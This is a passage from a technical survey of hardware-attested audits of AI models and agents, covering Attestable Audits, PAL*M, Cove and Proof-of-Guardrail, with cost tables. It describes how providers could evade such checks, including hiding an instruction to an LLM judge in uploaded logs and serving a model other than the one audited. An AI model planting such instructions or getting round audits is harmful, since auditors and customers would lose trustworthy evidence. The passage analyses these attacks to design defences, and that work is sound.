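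For an agent, the statement is incomplete because it contains no separate hash for the system prompt, the tools or the sampling settings. In the benchmark runs, these came with each task. For multiple-choice questions, the prompt described the model as a knowledgeable assistant and told it to answer with a single letter, and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, was 0.25. For the toxicity test, a different prompt called the model a helpful assistant, and the temperature was 0.3. Both the audit's statement and the answer's statement would need a hash of the whole configuration. Otherwise, a seller could add instructions to approve every refund without changing HASH(M).

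Schnabl and colleagues' design requires trust in the hardware vendor but not in the host. Their prototype runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves, where Amazon is both. They suggest running the audit on several vendors' TEEs, so that each reader can choose which attestation to believe. That makes it harder to pass off a false score, but it weakens secrecy, because breaking any one of the TEEs would expose the weights and the questions.

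### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions), XSum (summaries of news articles) and ToxicChat (users' messages, a few of which try to provoke a toxic reply). For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on ordinary processors and the 16-bit version on an NVIDIA L40S GPU.

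| | Enclave, 4 cores | Plain CPU, 4 cores | Plain CPU, 8 cores | L40S GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

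*Attestable Audits* states in its introduction and conclusion that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but by the prices above it costs about 48 times as much ($5.80 against $0.12). The 21.7 figure is the ratio of the plain four-core CPU to the GPU ($2.61 against $0.12), and the results section correctly describes it as the cost of running on CPUs. The enclave costs about 2.2 times as much as the plain CPU, which accounts for the rest of the difference. Dividing each hourly price by the speed gives nearly the same prices per token as the table, so the error is in the introduction and conclusion rather than the table.

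Most of the expense therefore comes from not using a GPU. The enclave is only about 10% slower than the plain CPU on the same number of cores. It costs twice as much because Nitro takes the enclave's cores and memory from a larger rented machine, and the host has to keep part of that machine.

This is tolerable for benchmarks with short answers, but an agent's test is longer. If each of 500 refund trials used 20,000 tokens, the test would need 10 million tokens. At the measured speed, one enclave would take about 63 days and cost $580, while the GPU would take about 14 hours and cost $12. The measured speeds exclude the time to copy the model into the enclave, which is two minutes at most.

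Schnabl and colleagues expected a version on GPUs with their own TEEs to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which Pour Demain, a Brussels policy think tank, ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. With standard serving software, the confidential mode added 6.7% to the running time. McCann-Sayles and Verma have an interest in the result, since their company's platform hosted the test, and they do not explain what protects the links between the eight GPUs. Even so, the factor of 48 now appears to reflect mainly the one prototype on which it was measured.

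### When the audited model is not the served model

The preparation step lets a provider audit the quantized model and serve the full one. The attestation shows only that the enclave made one model from the other. Schnabl and colleagues write that the provider can then convince others that the audit is "a valid approximation", but whether a score carries over depends on how similarly the two models behave, which has to be tested.

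"Attestable Audits" reports MMLU accuracy of 51.4% in the enclave and 58.9% for the 16-bit model on the GPU, a gap of 7.5 points. Quantization probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the GPU run also used different serving software and a different context size (the amount of text the model can take in at once). Random sampling adds noise too, as the three runs of the same 4-bit model ranged from 48.6% to 52.6%.

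The two figures may be based on different sets of answers. Leaving out answers that were not a readable letter raises the enclave's accuracy to 57.4%. For the GPU, the text gives both 54.6% and 58.9%, in a sentence that doesn't make clear how they differ. If 58.9% also excludes unreadable answers, the gap is 1.5 points without those answers and 3.2 points with all answers counted. With 500 questions, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

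A separate comparison outside the enclave kept the prompts and settings the same. The 4-bit model answered 56.2% of MMLU questions correctly and the 8-bit model 57.5%, counting only readable answers. Of 500 responses to ToxicChat prompts, 12 were toxic at 4 bits and 11 at 8 bits. Quantization to 4 bits may well leave average scores largely unchanged, at least for this model, but none of these runs included the full 16-bit model.

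A shop worried about forged receipts has less reason to be reassured, because similar averages can hide a difference on the few cases that matter. For example, two models can each give 12 toxic responses, but to different prompts. If the quantized agent pays out on none of 500 forged receipts, its true failure rate is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, but this bound applies only to the quantized agent.

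The direction of the error also depends on the test. If an audit measures whether a model can help with something dangerous, a weakened copy will tend to score lower than the original, so the audit will make the served model look safer than it is. A dishonest provider could exploit this by training many versions and submitting one whose quantized copy passes where the full model would fail, and every signature in the chain would still be valid.

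Users can receive evidence about the full model only if it runs in an enclave while it serves them, and an enclave that can do this can also run the audit on the full model, perhaps slowly. The provider can instead serve the quantized model, which the protocol also allows. Either way, the audit's statement and the statement with each answer contain the same hash. If the provider can afford neither option, it could at least run a sample of the test on both models in an enclave and publish how often their answers differ.

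Larger TEEs will not eliminate quantization. At 16 bits, GLM-5.1 would need about 1.5 terabytes of memory, more than eight H200s have, so Pour Demain presumably ran it at lower precision. Quantization does not weaken the evidence if customers get the same quantized weights file that the auditor tested.

### First tests with real secrets

The Cambridge prototype was tested without any confidential material, since Llama's weights and the three benchmarks are public. In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a pilot with the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic that also used only public material. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* reports that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an open model, as a stand-in for its own, and that the test ran on an H100 in confidential mode with questions from a public biology dataset.

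In August 2026, Google DeepMind allowed such a test on a commercial model. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call it double-blind because the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, which works on AI auditing, tested it with unreleased prompts from the benchmarking consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts. OpenMined's PySyft software handled the submission and approval of each side's code and files, and the tests ran in GPU enclaves on Google's cloud.

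The pilot shows that a company and two evaluators could agree on such a procedure for assets they wanted to protect. Getting approval from Google's lawyers and security staff may have been as hard as setting up the enclave. But Google owned the model, ran the cloud and made Confidential Space, the product that protected the test. An evaluator who suspected Google of secretly looking at the test would need to know which parts of the evidence came from someone other than Google.

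Google and OpenMined announced the pilot without giving scores or describing a way for a Gemini customer to check that the public service runs the tested weights. Such a check would require something like the third step in "Attestable Audits", in which the serving enclave compares hashes and signs each answer.

An enclave can also give auditors access to a model's internal activations (the intermediate values it computes), as well as its prompts and responses. Activations might show signs of a hidden ability even when the model behaves well on every test question. Pour Demain copied them out during runs with vllm-lens, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute. With the tool attached, the confidential mode's overhead for GLM-5.1 was 33.4% instead of 6.7%.

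The jump comes from how the processor controls the GPU. Normally, the processor records the hundreds of operations behind one token and has the GPU replay them on a single instruction. The tool needs to step in after each layer, so the processor has to issue the operations one by one, and in confidential mode encryption slows each exchange between the two. The percentages understate how much inspecting the model's internals slows it down, because in McCann-Sayles and Verma's timings, running without the recording took about three and a half times as long even with confidential mode off.

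OpenMined concludes that the remaining obstacle to deep audits is institutional design, and no longer physics or economics. That conclusion seems premature after one such measurement on an open model, and the researcher who took the measurement has since joined OpenMined. The test does show that cost is not a good reason to refuse a short inspection.

### Building an audit from reusable stages

A protocol like the Cambridge one fits a fixed arrangement of one provider, one auditor and one test. If the shop wanted a second auditor to check how the agent handles customers' data, somebody would have to extend the protocol and work out again who verifies which enclave's key. *Cove*, a 2026 framework, addresses this by treating each attested computation as a stage that people can combine with other stages.

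In general terms, each stage yields a property attestation, and two stages fit together if the output hash of one is an input hash of the next. With invented hashes, an audit of the refund agent could look like this:

1. The quantization program turns weights 7c1e into weights 3fa9.
2. The first auditor's program runs test 55d9 on weights 3fa9 and gives a score of 500 out of 500.
3. The second auditor's program runs test c87b on weights 3fa9 and gives a score of 92%.
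4. The serving program loads weights 3fa9 and answers the shop.

The second auditor can add stage 3 without changing the other stages or seeing the first auditor's questions. The shop checks the signatures, confirms that 3fa9 appears wherever it should, and decides whether to accept each of the four programs. If it distrusts one program, it knows which results to disregard. But combining stages does not make any of them stronger. If stage 4 had loaded 7c1e, the chain would still be connected through stage 1, and the shop would face the same quantization gap.

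Cove's developers describe three uses of increasing complexity. In capability-attested inference, answers presumably come with evidence of what the model can do, much as in the Cambridge serving step. Attested confidential benchmarks run a secret test on a model whose weights are also secret. In bilateral capability verification, two parties would each prove something about their own model to the other, which could matter to rival developers who have agreed on a limit. The developers have demonstrated one of the three, a confidential benchmark, end to end on Intel TDX and published the code. The demonstration shows that the parts work together, but not how the framework would hold up between parties who are actively trying to cheat.

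The demonstration ran on dstack, open-source software from Phala's cloud service that starts containers in TDX virtual machines, so it relies on dstack's chain of trust. As *Dstack* (2025) explains, a smart contract (a program on a blockchain) holds the digests of approved operating system images, and several keyholders must sign to change the list. The shop would have to trust these keyholders, although no single one could approve a bad image. Anyone can rebuild the operating system from source and check the result against the list. Reproducible builds are often impractical for complex applications, so dstack can also compile an application inside the TEE from a named snapshot of its source code and include the measurement of the result in a quote.

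zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack*, an outside security review, found that code running before the application starts could be used to leak secrets under the default key service. The reviewers also noted that they had overlooked some parts of that service, and recommended a further audit of it and of the Rust program that verifies Intel's quotes. Phala may have corrected these points since. They still matter for an audit framework, because a flaw in the key service could expose the weights and questions of every party at once.

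When several parties' programs share one machine, hashes of the programs are not enough either. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) criticises an existing platform, Cocos AI, because its attested manifest lists the programs and datasets but not how data may move between them. An auditor's program could then pass the provider's data to another program in the same enclave. The 2cVM design adds the permitted data channels to the attested manifest, so each party can check them before uploading anything. The policies in MICA, the system by Al Sadi and colleagues, have a similar purpose but restrict channels between whole virtual machines.

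### A language model as the judge

A program can score multiple-choice answers by comparing each letter with the correct one, but some benchmarks need a model to classify the responses. In the comparison of quantization levels, the figure of 12 in 500 depends on which responses DistilBERT, a small language model, classified as toxic. The hash of the audit code must cover the weights of any such classifier, or a provider and a cooperating auditor could swap in a more lenient one.

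A design called an "auditor in a box" gives the judge a much larger role. Suppose the shop wants to know whether the seller's agent has ever paid out on a receipt that it had itself identified as forged. The evidence is in the seller's conversation logs, which contain other customers' data. The shop and the seller choose an open language model as the judge, then write and sign a plan that specifies the inputs, the code to run, the judge's prompts and the permitted output. The seller uploads the logs to a TEE, where the judge reads them and outputs only a yes or a no.

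Attestation can prove to the shop that this judge, with this prompt, read the uploaded logs and that the TEE released only the agreed output. Attestation cannot prove that the seller uploaded all its logs or that the judge's answer is right.

If the judge wrongly reports a violation, the seller can supply the missing context and ask for a second run under a prompt that both sides accept. A dishonest seller could use the same procedure to try different wordings until the judge no longer reports a violation, so the TEE should also record rejected appeals in a log that the shop can read.

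Deliberate manipulation is harder to deal with. The seller could hide an instruction to the judge in one of the conversations. Because both sides must be able to inspect the judge, its weights are open, and the seller can practise on a private copy until the trick works. The plan could name several judges and let the TEE pick one at random, so the seller would need an instruction that works on all of them. The shop could also place a secret filter in front of the judge. The seller can't practise against a filter it has never seen, but it would have to let unknown code read its logs, and would want strict limits on what that code can send out.

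Whether the judge model is reliable is therefore a separate question from which model ran. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system on TDX and an H100 in which models carry out tasks on several parties' private documents. To prevent bias in the evaluation, the supervising model, Qwen3-8B, comes from a different vendor and architecture family than the three models it supervises. This makes the supervisor less likely to favour a related model or to miss the errors that model misses, but it doesn't establish how often the supervisor is right. Adding another model to check the supervisor would raise the same question about that model.

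Somebody has to test the judge on cases that people have already labelled. The parties can run that test as an attested audit too, with the judge's weights in place of the seller's. The judge's error rates affect what the shop can conclude, particularly when the output is a single bit. Suppose the judge reads 1,000 conversations one at a time and wrongly reports a violation in 2% of harmless ones. It would flag about 20 conversations from an honest seller, so the answer to the shop's question would almost always be yes. The shop and the seller could instead agree to release the number of flagged conversations. That would reveal a little more about the logs, but the shop could compare the number with the 20 it would expect from an honest seller.

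## PAL*M and proofs of evaluation and inference

The Cambridge protocol signs one kind of test result and the answers that follow from it. A seller may also fine-tune a model, quantize it and run several tests on it, and a customer could want compatible evidence about each operation. *PAL\*M* (January 2026), by Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues at the University of Waterloo, Aalto University and KTH in Stockholm, proposes a scheme for this. It defines which inputs and outputs the hardware's signature has to cover for each operation on a language model.

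### Laminator and Atlas

Developers often publish a model card, a short document with a model's accuracy, training data and known limits, and readers have to trust them to fill it in truthfully. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the developer's unverified claims with a quote from Intel's SGX, a TEE that holds a single program. A Python script, the measurer, reads the model and the data into the enclave and hashes them. It then runs the operation, such as an accuracy test, and puts a hash of the result in the quote's data field. The enclave's own measurement covers the script and its libraries. The customer's software lists which script may attest to which property, because otherwise somebody could present a genuine quote from a script that always reports 99% accuracy.

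Laminator ran only on ordinary processors and only with small classifiers of up to 14.7 million parameters. Measuring and attesting added at most about 2% to the running time of dataset statistics, training and accuracy tests. For single predictions, the overhead ranged from 39% to 3,955%, because a quote takes about 30 milliseconds and the smallest model's prediction takes less than one.

To reduce this overhead, Duddu and colleagues let the enclave generate a signing key when it starts. The hardware attests to the public key once, and the enclave then signs each prediction in software. They report a remaining overhead of 0.17% to 1.17%, and Duddu's later slide deck, *Towards Verifiable ML Properties using Trusted Hardware*, repeats the range. These figures are ratios mislabelled as percentages. For the smallest model, signing and hashing added 0.88 milliseconds to a baseline of 0.75, which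 is 117%, so the true range is 17% to 117%. That is still far below 3,955%, and the technique suits language models better because their answers take seconds.

Models also pass through several organisations before anyone uses them. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), a framework from Intel Labs, attests the steps in that process. A client program in each pipeline hashes every file that enters or leaves, records how the step ran, signs the record with a key from a TEE and sends it to a transparency log. Each record contains the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a deployed model back to its training data and detect skipped steps. In preliminary tests on small models, Atlas added less than 8% to training time.

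Chantasantitam and colleagues distinguish PAL*M from Atlas by what each proves. Atlas proves that files went through the expected pipeline steps, while PAL*M proves that an output has a defined relationship to its inputs. The two overlap because Atlas also signs the hashes of inputs and outputs. The practical differences seem more important. Atlas does not cover work done on a GPU. It also hashes each file as a whole, which leaves a gap when a program later reads single records from that file on a disk the host controls.

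### What each proof contains

Every definition specifies the inputs, the output, the property that relates them, and the measurements that go into the quote. The table gives the definitions for an evaluation, a single answer and an answer within a longer conversation. M is the model, D the test dataset, q the query and r the response. T is the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers that a model processes.

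| | Proof of evaluation | Proof of inference | Proof of session inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | M, T, D | M, T, q | M, T, q |
| Output | Score | r | r and the session history H |
| Property | The score came from Eval(M, T, D) | r = M(T(q)) | r = M(T(earlier history ‖ q)) |
| Measurements | Hashes of M, T, D and the score | Hashes of M, T, q and r | Hashes of M, T, q, r and H |

If the operation used a GPU, the measurements also include the GPU's own attestation.

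The property is the claim the customer cares about. The quote contains only hashes, so the seller can keep the weights secret. The customer again relies on a review of the measured program, this time to know that it signs these hashes only after running the operation. For a refund agent that exchanges ten messages with a customer, only the session definition fits, because the model's tenth reply depends on everything before it.

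### One request, from challenge to quote

Suppose an auditor requests an evaluation of the refund agent's model, and the shop reads the result later. Before the request arrives, the seller's host starts a confidential virtual machine from the framework's software image, and Intel's TDX module measures that image. The host gives the virtual machine sole use of an H100 GPU, and the virtual machine and GPU set up an encrypted session, as in the private inference services.

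1. The auditor sends the name of the operation, a challenge and the test. The seller supplies the model, and the host saves everything to disk.
2. The virtual machine reads the files into its protected memory and hashes them there. If the host altered a file on disk, the hash will show it.
3. The virtual machine runs the test with the help of the GPU, then hashes the score.
4. It binds the operation, the challenge and the hashes of the inputs and outputs to the report through the data field.
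5. The processor produces a local report that covers this field and the measurements of the image and the TDX module. It adds an authentication code, which requires a secret key inside the processor.
6. The host takes the report to the quoting enclave, a small Intel program in an SGX enclave. This program checks the authentication code and signs a quote that outsiders can verify.
7. The auditor receives the quote, along with the score if it is not confidential, and passes both to the shop.

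The shop first appraises the quote as usual, against reference values for the image, the TDX module and the GPU, and then checks the hashes of the model, test and score.

Chantasantitam and colleagues recommend deriving the challenge from a timestamp, since the shop cannot choose a nonce for a test that has already run. They make an exception for single answers, because a seller could repeat a query until the model gives a good reply and then present only that one. For these, they propose that the verifier publish nonces that expire, which limits the seller's time but still allows several attempts per nonce. They also suggest that the verifier accept only session proofs, which reveal the earlier replies in a conversation, but a seller could get around this by starting a new session for each attempt.

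### Test and training data on an untrusted disk

Step 2 is simple if all the data fits into the virtual machine's memory, because the program can hash it once and nobody outside can change it afterwards. Training sets are often too large for that. The Pile, a well-known text dataset, takes up more than 800 GB, and the prototype's virtual machine had 128 GB of memory. Common machine-learning software therefore leaves the dataset on disk and fetches each record when it needs it. The host controls the disk, so it could give the program one version of a record for hashing and another for training.

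The program has to hash each record when it uses it. But training software usually reads records in random order, and an ordinary running hash, like the one in a TPM register, would give a different value for every order, so nobody could publish a reference value for the dataset.

The framework uses a multiset hash instead, which depends on which records the program read and how often, but not on their order. Clarke, Devadas and colleagues (2003) introduced this kind of function in *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and their Application to Memory Integrity Checking*. The version used here is a product:

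MSH(S) = ∏ h(b)^n(b)

The product runs over the distinct records b in the collection S. The function h turns a record into a large number, n(b) is how many times b occurs in S, and the multiplication is modulo a large prime. The program multiplies the running product by h(b) each time it processes a record b, so it has to store only that product.

A host could still cheat by swapping records. If the program requests record 1 and receives record 2, then requests record 2 and receives record 1, the product does not change. But the host has chosen the order of training, which can affect properties such as the model's fairness. Chantasantitam and colleagues prevent this by hashing each record together with the index the program requested.

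Suppose a dataset has three records, A, B and C, the prime is 101, and h gives 7, 12 and 30 for the records alone. With the correct indices, h gives 5 for A‖1, 19 for B‖2 and 40 for C‖3. With the wrong indices, it gives 22 for B‖1 and 61 for A‖2.

| What the host delivers for requests 1, 2 and 3 | Records alone | Records with index |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (honest) | 7 × 12 × 30 → 96 | 5 × 19 × 40 → 63 |
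| B, A, C (swapped) | 12 × 7 × 30 → 96 | 22 × 61 × 40 → 49 |
| A, A, C (B left out) | 7 × 7 × 30 → 56 | 5 × 61 × 40 → 80 |

Both methods detect the missing record, but only the second detects the swap. If an honest host serves the program's requests in another order, such as 3, 1, 2, the second method still gives 63.

With a prime as small as 101, an attacker could easily find other records with the same product. The prototype uses a 2,048-bit prime. Clarke and colleagues' security proof for this function treats h as an ideal random function and assumes that discrete logarithms are hard to compute, a standard assumption in cryptography.

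The method works only if the program reads every record exactly once. A test that draws 500 receipts at random from a pool of 5,000 would instead need a tree of hashes, which lets the program check each record separately with somewhat more overhead. If a benchmark's publisher has released only an ordinary SHA-256 hash, it won't match the kind the framework uses. The framework handles this with a "proof of binding", in which the program computes both kinds of hash from the same data and signs them together. This took 337.5 seconds for a hundredth of BookCorpus, a collection of text from novels. The full collection would take about nine hours at that rate, but every later user of the dataset can reuse the result.

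### What the formal verification covers

Chantasantitam and colleagues checked the protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a tool that either finds an attack on a formal model of a protocol or proves that the model allows none. The attacker in their model controls the network, the disk and the host's software. They modelled four cases, combining data in memory or on disk with public or private outputs. In each case, Tamarin proved that the signing keys stay secret and that the verifier accepts a quote only if Intel's quoting enclave signed it after a valid authentication code. It also proved that an accepted quote reports the correct image, inputs and output.

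The proof assumes that the processor, the TDX module, the quoting enclave and the program in the virtual machine behave correctly. Side channels and physical attacks, such as tapping the memory bus or swapping the GPU, are out of scope. The model also treats the GPU and the virtual machine as one inseparable unit, so it does not cover the case where the host later assigns a different GPU. Chantasantitam and colleagues rely on the encrypted session to prevent that. The operation is an abstract function in the model, so Tamarin did not check whether the Python code computes a benchmark score correctly.

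For data on disk, the Tamarin proof assumes, rather than proves, that two runs with the same multiset read the records in the same order. This holds in the model, where the program always requests records 1, 2, 3 and so on, but not in the real framework, which is designed to allow random order. Chantasantitam and colleagues supply a separate proof by hand that covers random order, but it shows only that the host delivered the right record for each index, unless the host found a collision in the multiset hash. A proof of training therefore establishes which data the program used, but not the order, unless the training settings fix it.

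The result for private outputs also relies on Tamarin's assumption that a hash reveals nothing about its input. But a test with 500 trials has only 501 possible scores, and anyone who knows the format can hash all of them and see which one matches the quote. To keep a score secret, the program would have to hash it together with a random value.

Measurements taken at launch also miss later changes. The first author returned to this problem in an August 2026 master's thesis, *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems* (Chantasantitam, 2026), which considers an attacker who loads malicious weights after launch or corrupts the weights in memory. The thesis presents EVOLVE, which rewrites an application so that its memory accesses and indirect calls pass through a monitor. The monitor checks that only the right part of the program modifies the output. Chantasantitam tested EVOLVE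 on a program that routes inputs between classifiers, so its overhead for a large language model is unknown.

### What the proofs cost

The prototype ran each experiment five times on a single H100. The table gives the extra time as a share of the total. The comparison runs also used TDX, so the figures exclude the overhead of confidential computing itself.

| Operation | Data in memory | Data read from disk |
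|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing a dataset | 0.4% | 37.6% |
| Training GPT-2 | 0.01% | 5.6% |
| Fine-tuning, three models | 0.1–0.2% | 1.4–2.3% |
| Evaluation on MMLU, three models | 0.9–2.5% | 7.7–11.2% |
| Evaluation on translation, three models | 0.1–0.4% | 0.2–0.5% |
| One answer from Llama-3.1-8B | 66.4% | not tested |
| A 50-prompt session with Llama-3.1-8B | 11.4% | not tested |

The abstract gives the overhead as less than 11% for common operations, but the highest MMLU figure and the Llama session slightly exceed that. The overhead also looks smaller as a share of the total time than as a percentage increase over the original time. One answer from Llama took 14.5 seconds without the proof and 43.3 seconds with it, about three times as long.

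Almost all of that increase came from hashing 15 GB of weights, which took 27 seconds. Producing the quote and the GPU's attestation took less than one second. The session hashed the weights once for all 50 prompts, so the added time per answer was much lower. A server could also hash the weights when it loads them and reuse the hash, together with Laminator's signing key, for every customer. This would be secure only if nobody altered the weights in memory between answers, which is the attack that EVOLVE addresses.

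Larger models would make this more pressing. Measuring the same Llama weights took about 10 seconds in the MMLU runs and 28 in the translation runs. At those speeds, hashing GLM-5.1's 744 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take 8 to 23 minutes unless the server split the work among several processors. The prototype also assumes that the weights fit into one GPU's memory, which GLM-5.1's would not.

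For data on disk, the multiset hash takes about 2.3 to 2.6 milliseconds per record, whatever the operation. That adds substantially to the time for preprocessing, which takes only a few milliseconds per record, but very little to the time for translation, which took Llama 2.4 seconds per sentence. A version of the hash based on elliptic curves cut the measuring time by 47%, but its running time depends on the data, so Chantasantitam and colleagues advise using it only for public datasets. Measuring an agent's test would add relatively little time with either version, because each trial involves many model calls. Hashing 500 forged receipts would take little more than a second.

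### Joining three proofs about one model

A customer can combine proofs in which the same model hash appears. With invented hashes, the refund agent's seller might supply these:

| Proof | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Base weights 1d40, tokenizer 6ab3, training settings c915, examples 88c2 | Weights 7c1e |
| Evaluation | Weights 7c1e, tokenizer 6ab3, test 55d9 | 500 of 500 forged receipts refused |
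| Inference | Weights 7c1e, tokenizer 6ab3, customer's message 30fe | Reply a77b |

Together they support the claim that somebody fine-tuned model 1d40 on examples 88c2, that the resulting model refused all 500 forged receipts in test 55d9, and that this same model wrote reply a77b to message 30fe. The shop also has to compare the tokenizers, since a different tokenizer could change the text that the same weights process.

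Fine-tuning can complicate the match. A common method, LoRA, leaves the base weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, which is stored in a separate file. The definition of fine-tuning lists an adapter as a possible input, but the definitions of evaluation and inference list only a model and a tokenizer. The seller would have to merge the adapter into the base weights before testing, or treat the two files as one model and hash them together. If the seller hashed only the base weights, the hashes for the evaluation and the answer could match even though different adapters were used.

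Hashes can't show some properties, such as the quality of test 55d9. For these, Duddu and colleagues propose that outside organisations sign certificates, for example that a dataset with a certain hash is a recognised benchmark. The shop adds the certificate to the chain and trusts whoever signed it. A proof of inference doesn't refer to any evaluation, so the shop collects and matches the proofs itself. If 7c1e had failed another test, the seller could leave out that proof. A transparency log for all evaluations would make leaving it out harder.

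### From a model to an agent

The compound claim is about a model, but the shop is buying an agent. PAL*M's definitions of training and fine-tuning include a hash of the settings, but its definitions of evaluation and inference do not. Like the Cambridge statement, the evaluation and inference definitions have no separate entry for the agent configuration, although they may cover parts of it indirectly.

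| Part of the agent | What the existing proofs may cover | What an agent's proof would need |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The query's hash, if the prompt is part of the query | A separate hash in the evaluation and in each answer |
| Sampling settings and permissions | The image's measurement, if they are fixed in the image | A hash of the values in use |
| Tools | The image's measurement, for tools that run inside the virtual machine | Hashes of the tools, and of every call and its result |
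| Memory | The query's or history's hash, if the program inserts the memory there | A hash at the start and after each change |
| Evaluation harness | The image's measurement | A hash of any options that the auditor sets at run time |

If the seller's secret system prompt is covered indirectly, by a hash it shares with the customer's message, the customer cannot recompute that hash or tell whether the seller has changed the prompt since the last answer. With a separate hash for the prompt, the customer could at least see that the prompt was the same as in the test.

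The simplest extension is the one that the Cambridge protocol needs too, a hash of the configuration C in both proofs. The evaluation's property would become

score = Eval(Agent(M, T, C), D)

The proof must cover more when an agent uses memory and tools, because they change what the agent does after the run has started. If the refund agent looks up an order in the shop's database, its reply depends on a record that was in neither the model nor the original query. The proof would have to treat that record as another input. It would then show what the database returned, but not whether the order was real. Duddu lists run-time attestation that monitors agents' tool use as future work.

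Other researchers have started from the agent. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes an architecture for agents that work across organisations. Before an agent runs, ATI compares the model, the code of selected tools and a hash of the system prompt with approved versions, and refuses the request if any differ. The Waterloo definitions leave out these parts. However, ATI's check runs inside the same process, in a simulation, and does not produce a signed report or measure the host, so a customer elsewhere could not verify it.

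*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes Omega, which comes closer. Omega measures its monitor and GPU, the agent's code and policy, and the models and their LoRA adapters in layers, so a later run has to measure only what is new. When the agent finishes, Omega also measures the user's input and policy and the result, and combines everything with the user's nonce in one report. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, Omega's agents include a hash-based identity for their full software configuration in messages to one another. The refund agent could therefore check a second agent before handing over a receipt. To connect such an identity to a test score, the auditor's harness would have to run the agent under the same configuration and include the identity in its proof of evaluation.

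## Proof-of-Guardrail and showing that a safeguard ran

An evaluation score applies to only one agent configuration, so a seller who edits the refund agent's system prompt every week would need a new test every week. Many sellers also use a guardrail, software that checks an agent's inputs, answers or tool calls and can block them. Some guardrails apply fixed rules, such as a ceiling on refunds, while others use a language model to judge whether a text is safe. A guardrail can stay the same when the agent changes, so it is easier to attest than the agent.

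*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets a developer prove with each answer that a named open-source guardrail ran, while keeping the prompt and the rest of the agent secret. The team works at Sahara AI, which develops software for AI agents, and the University of Southern California. Unlike Attestable Audits, the system does not require anyone to test the agent.

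Proof-of-Guardrail is meant to catch developers who advertise a guardrail and then leave it out or misconfigure it. Sahara AI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents, and What (Not) to Trust from It*, a web page about the system, gives an invented example. A company offers an investment assistant with "fact-checked responses" but has switched off the fact-checking. It has also told the assistant to promote the company's own stock, and users see only a confident recommendation to buy.

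### A public wrapper around a secret agent

The proof depends on the order in which the enclave loads its contents:

1. The developer starts an enclave with a public wrapper program that contains the guardrail and its settings. The platform measures this program as it loads.
2. The wrapper loads the private agent. The measurement does not cover the agent, so the developer can change it without affecting the measurement.
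3. A user sends a prompt x. The wrapper passes it to the agent and applies the guardrail to the prompt, the tool calls and the answer r.
4. The wrapper requests an attestation report with HASH(x ‖ r) in the data field.
5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with the one expected for the public wrapper, and recomputes the hash from the prompt and the answer.

If all three checks succeed, the refund shop knows that the answer came from a program containing this guardrail. The shop still relies on someone's review of the wrapper's source code to know that the agent cannot bypass the guardrail.

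The shop can get the expected measurement by rebuilding the wrapper from source or by trusting the image the developer released. Sahara AI recommends comparing the register that covers the application code. A careful shop would also compare the register that covers the whole enclave image, because a modified kernel could interfere with the guardrail without changing the application's hash.

### What the Telegram demonstration signs

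Jin and colleagues built a prototype for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that plans, uses tools and answers messages on platforms such as Telegram. Like the Cambridge prototype, this one runs in AWS Nitro Enclaves, so users have to trust Amazon. Inside the enclave, OpenClaw can reach a language model only through a local proxy server, which applies the guardrail to everything that passes through it.

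The demonstration's data field covers only the answer, not the user's prompt. If the refund agent worked this way, the seller could take an attested "Yes, this receipt is valid" from one conversation and show it in another. The report's timestamp would show that an answer was old, but not which receipt it was about.

The agent also decides which text to attest. It writes its intended answer into a tool call, and a server in the enclave hashes that text and obtains the report. The guardrail has already checked the text by then, because it came from the model through the proxy. But the agent writes its message to the user separately, so the two texts can differ. They do in the published sample conversation, where a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token. The agent's message begins "No. You should not put the entire $20,000", while the attested text begins "No. Do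 not put the whole".

The advice is the same, but the hash of the message would not match the report. A user who hashed only the text supplied with the report would get a match and might not notice the difference. The design in step 4 avoids this because the wrapper hashes the final answer itself.

### Tampering tests, delay and cost

Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of tampering. They changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, and each time the measurement no longer matched. They changed a random byte of the attestation 100 times, which always made the signature invalid. They also altered the answer 100 times, which always produced the wrong hash. These results confirm that the prototype uses its hashes and signatures correctly, since any other result would have pointed to a programming error. None of the tests involved a developer trying to fool the guardrail or an agent trying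 to get around it from inside the enclave.

Proof-of-Guardrail reports delays measured with two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, classifies prompts and answers as safe or unsafe. Loki extracts the factual claims from an answer and searches the web to check them.

| Task | In the enclave | On an ordinary server | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
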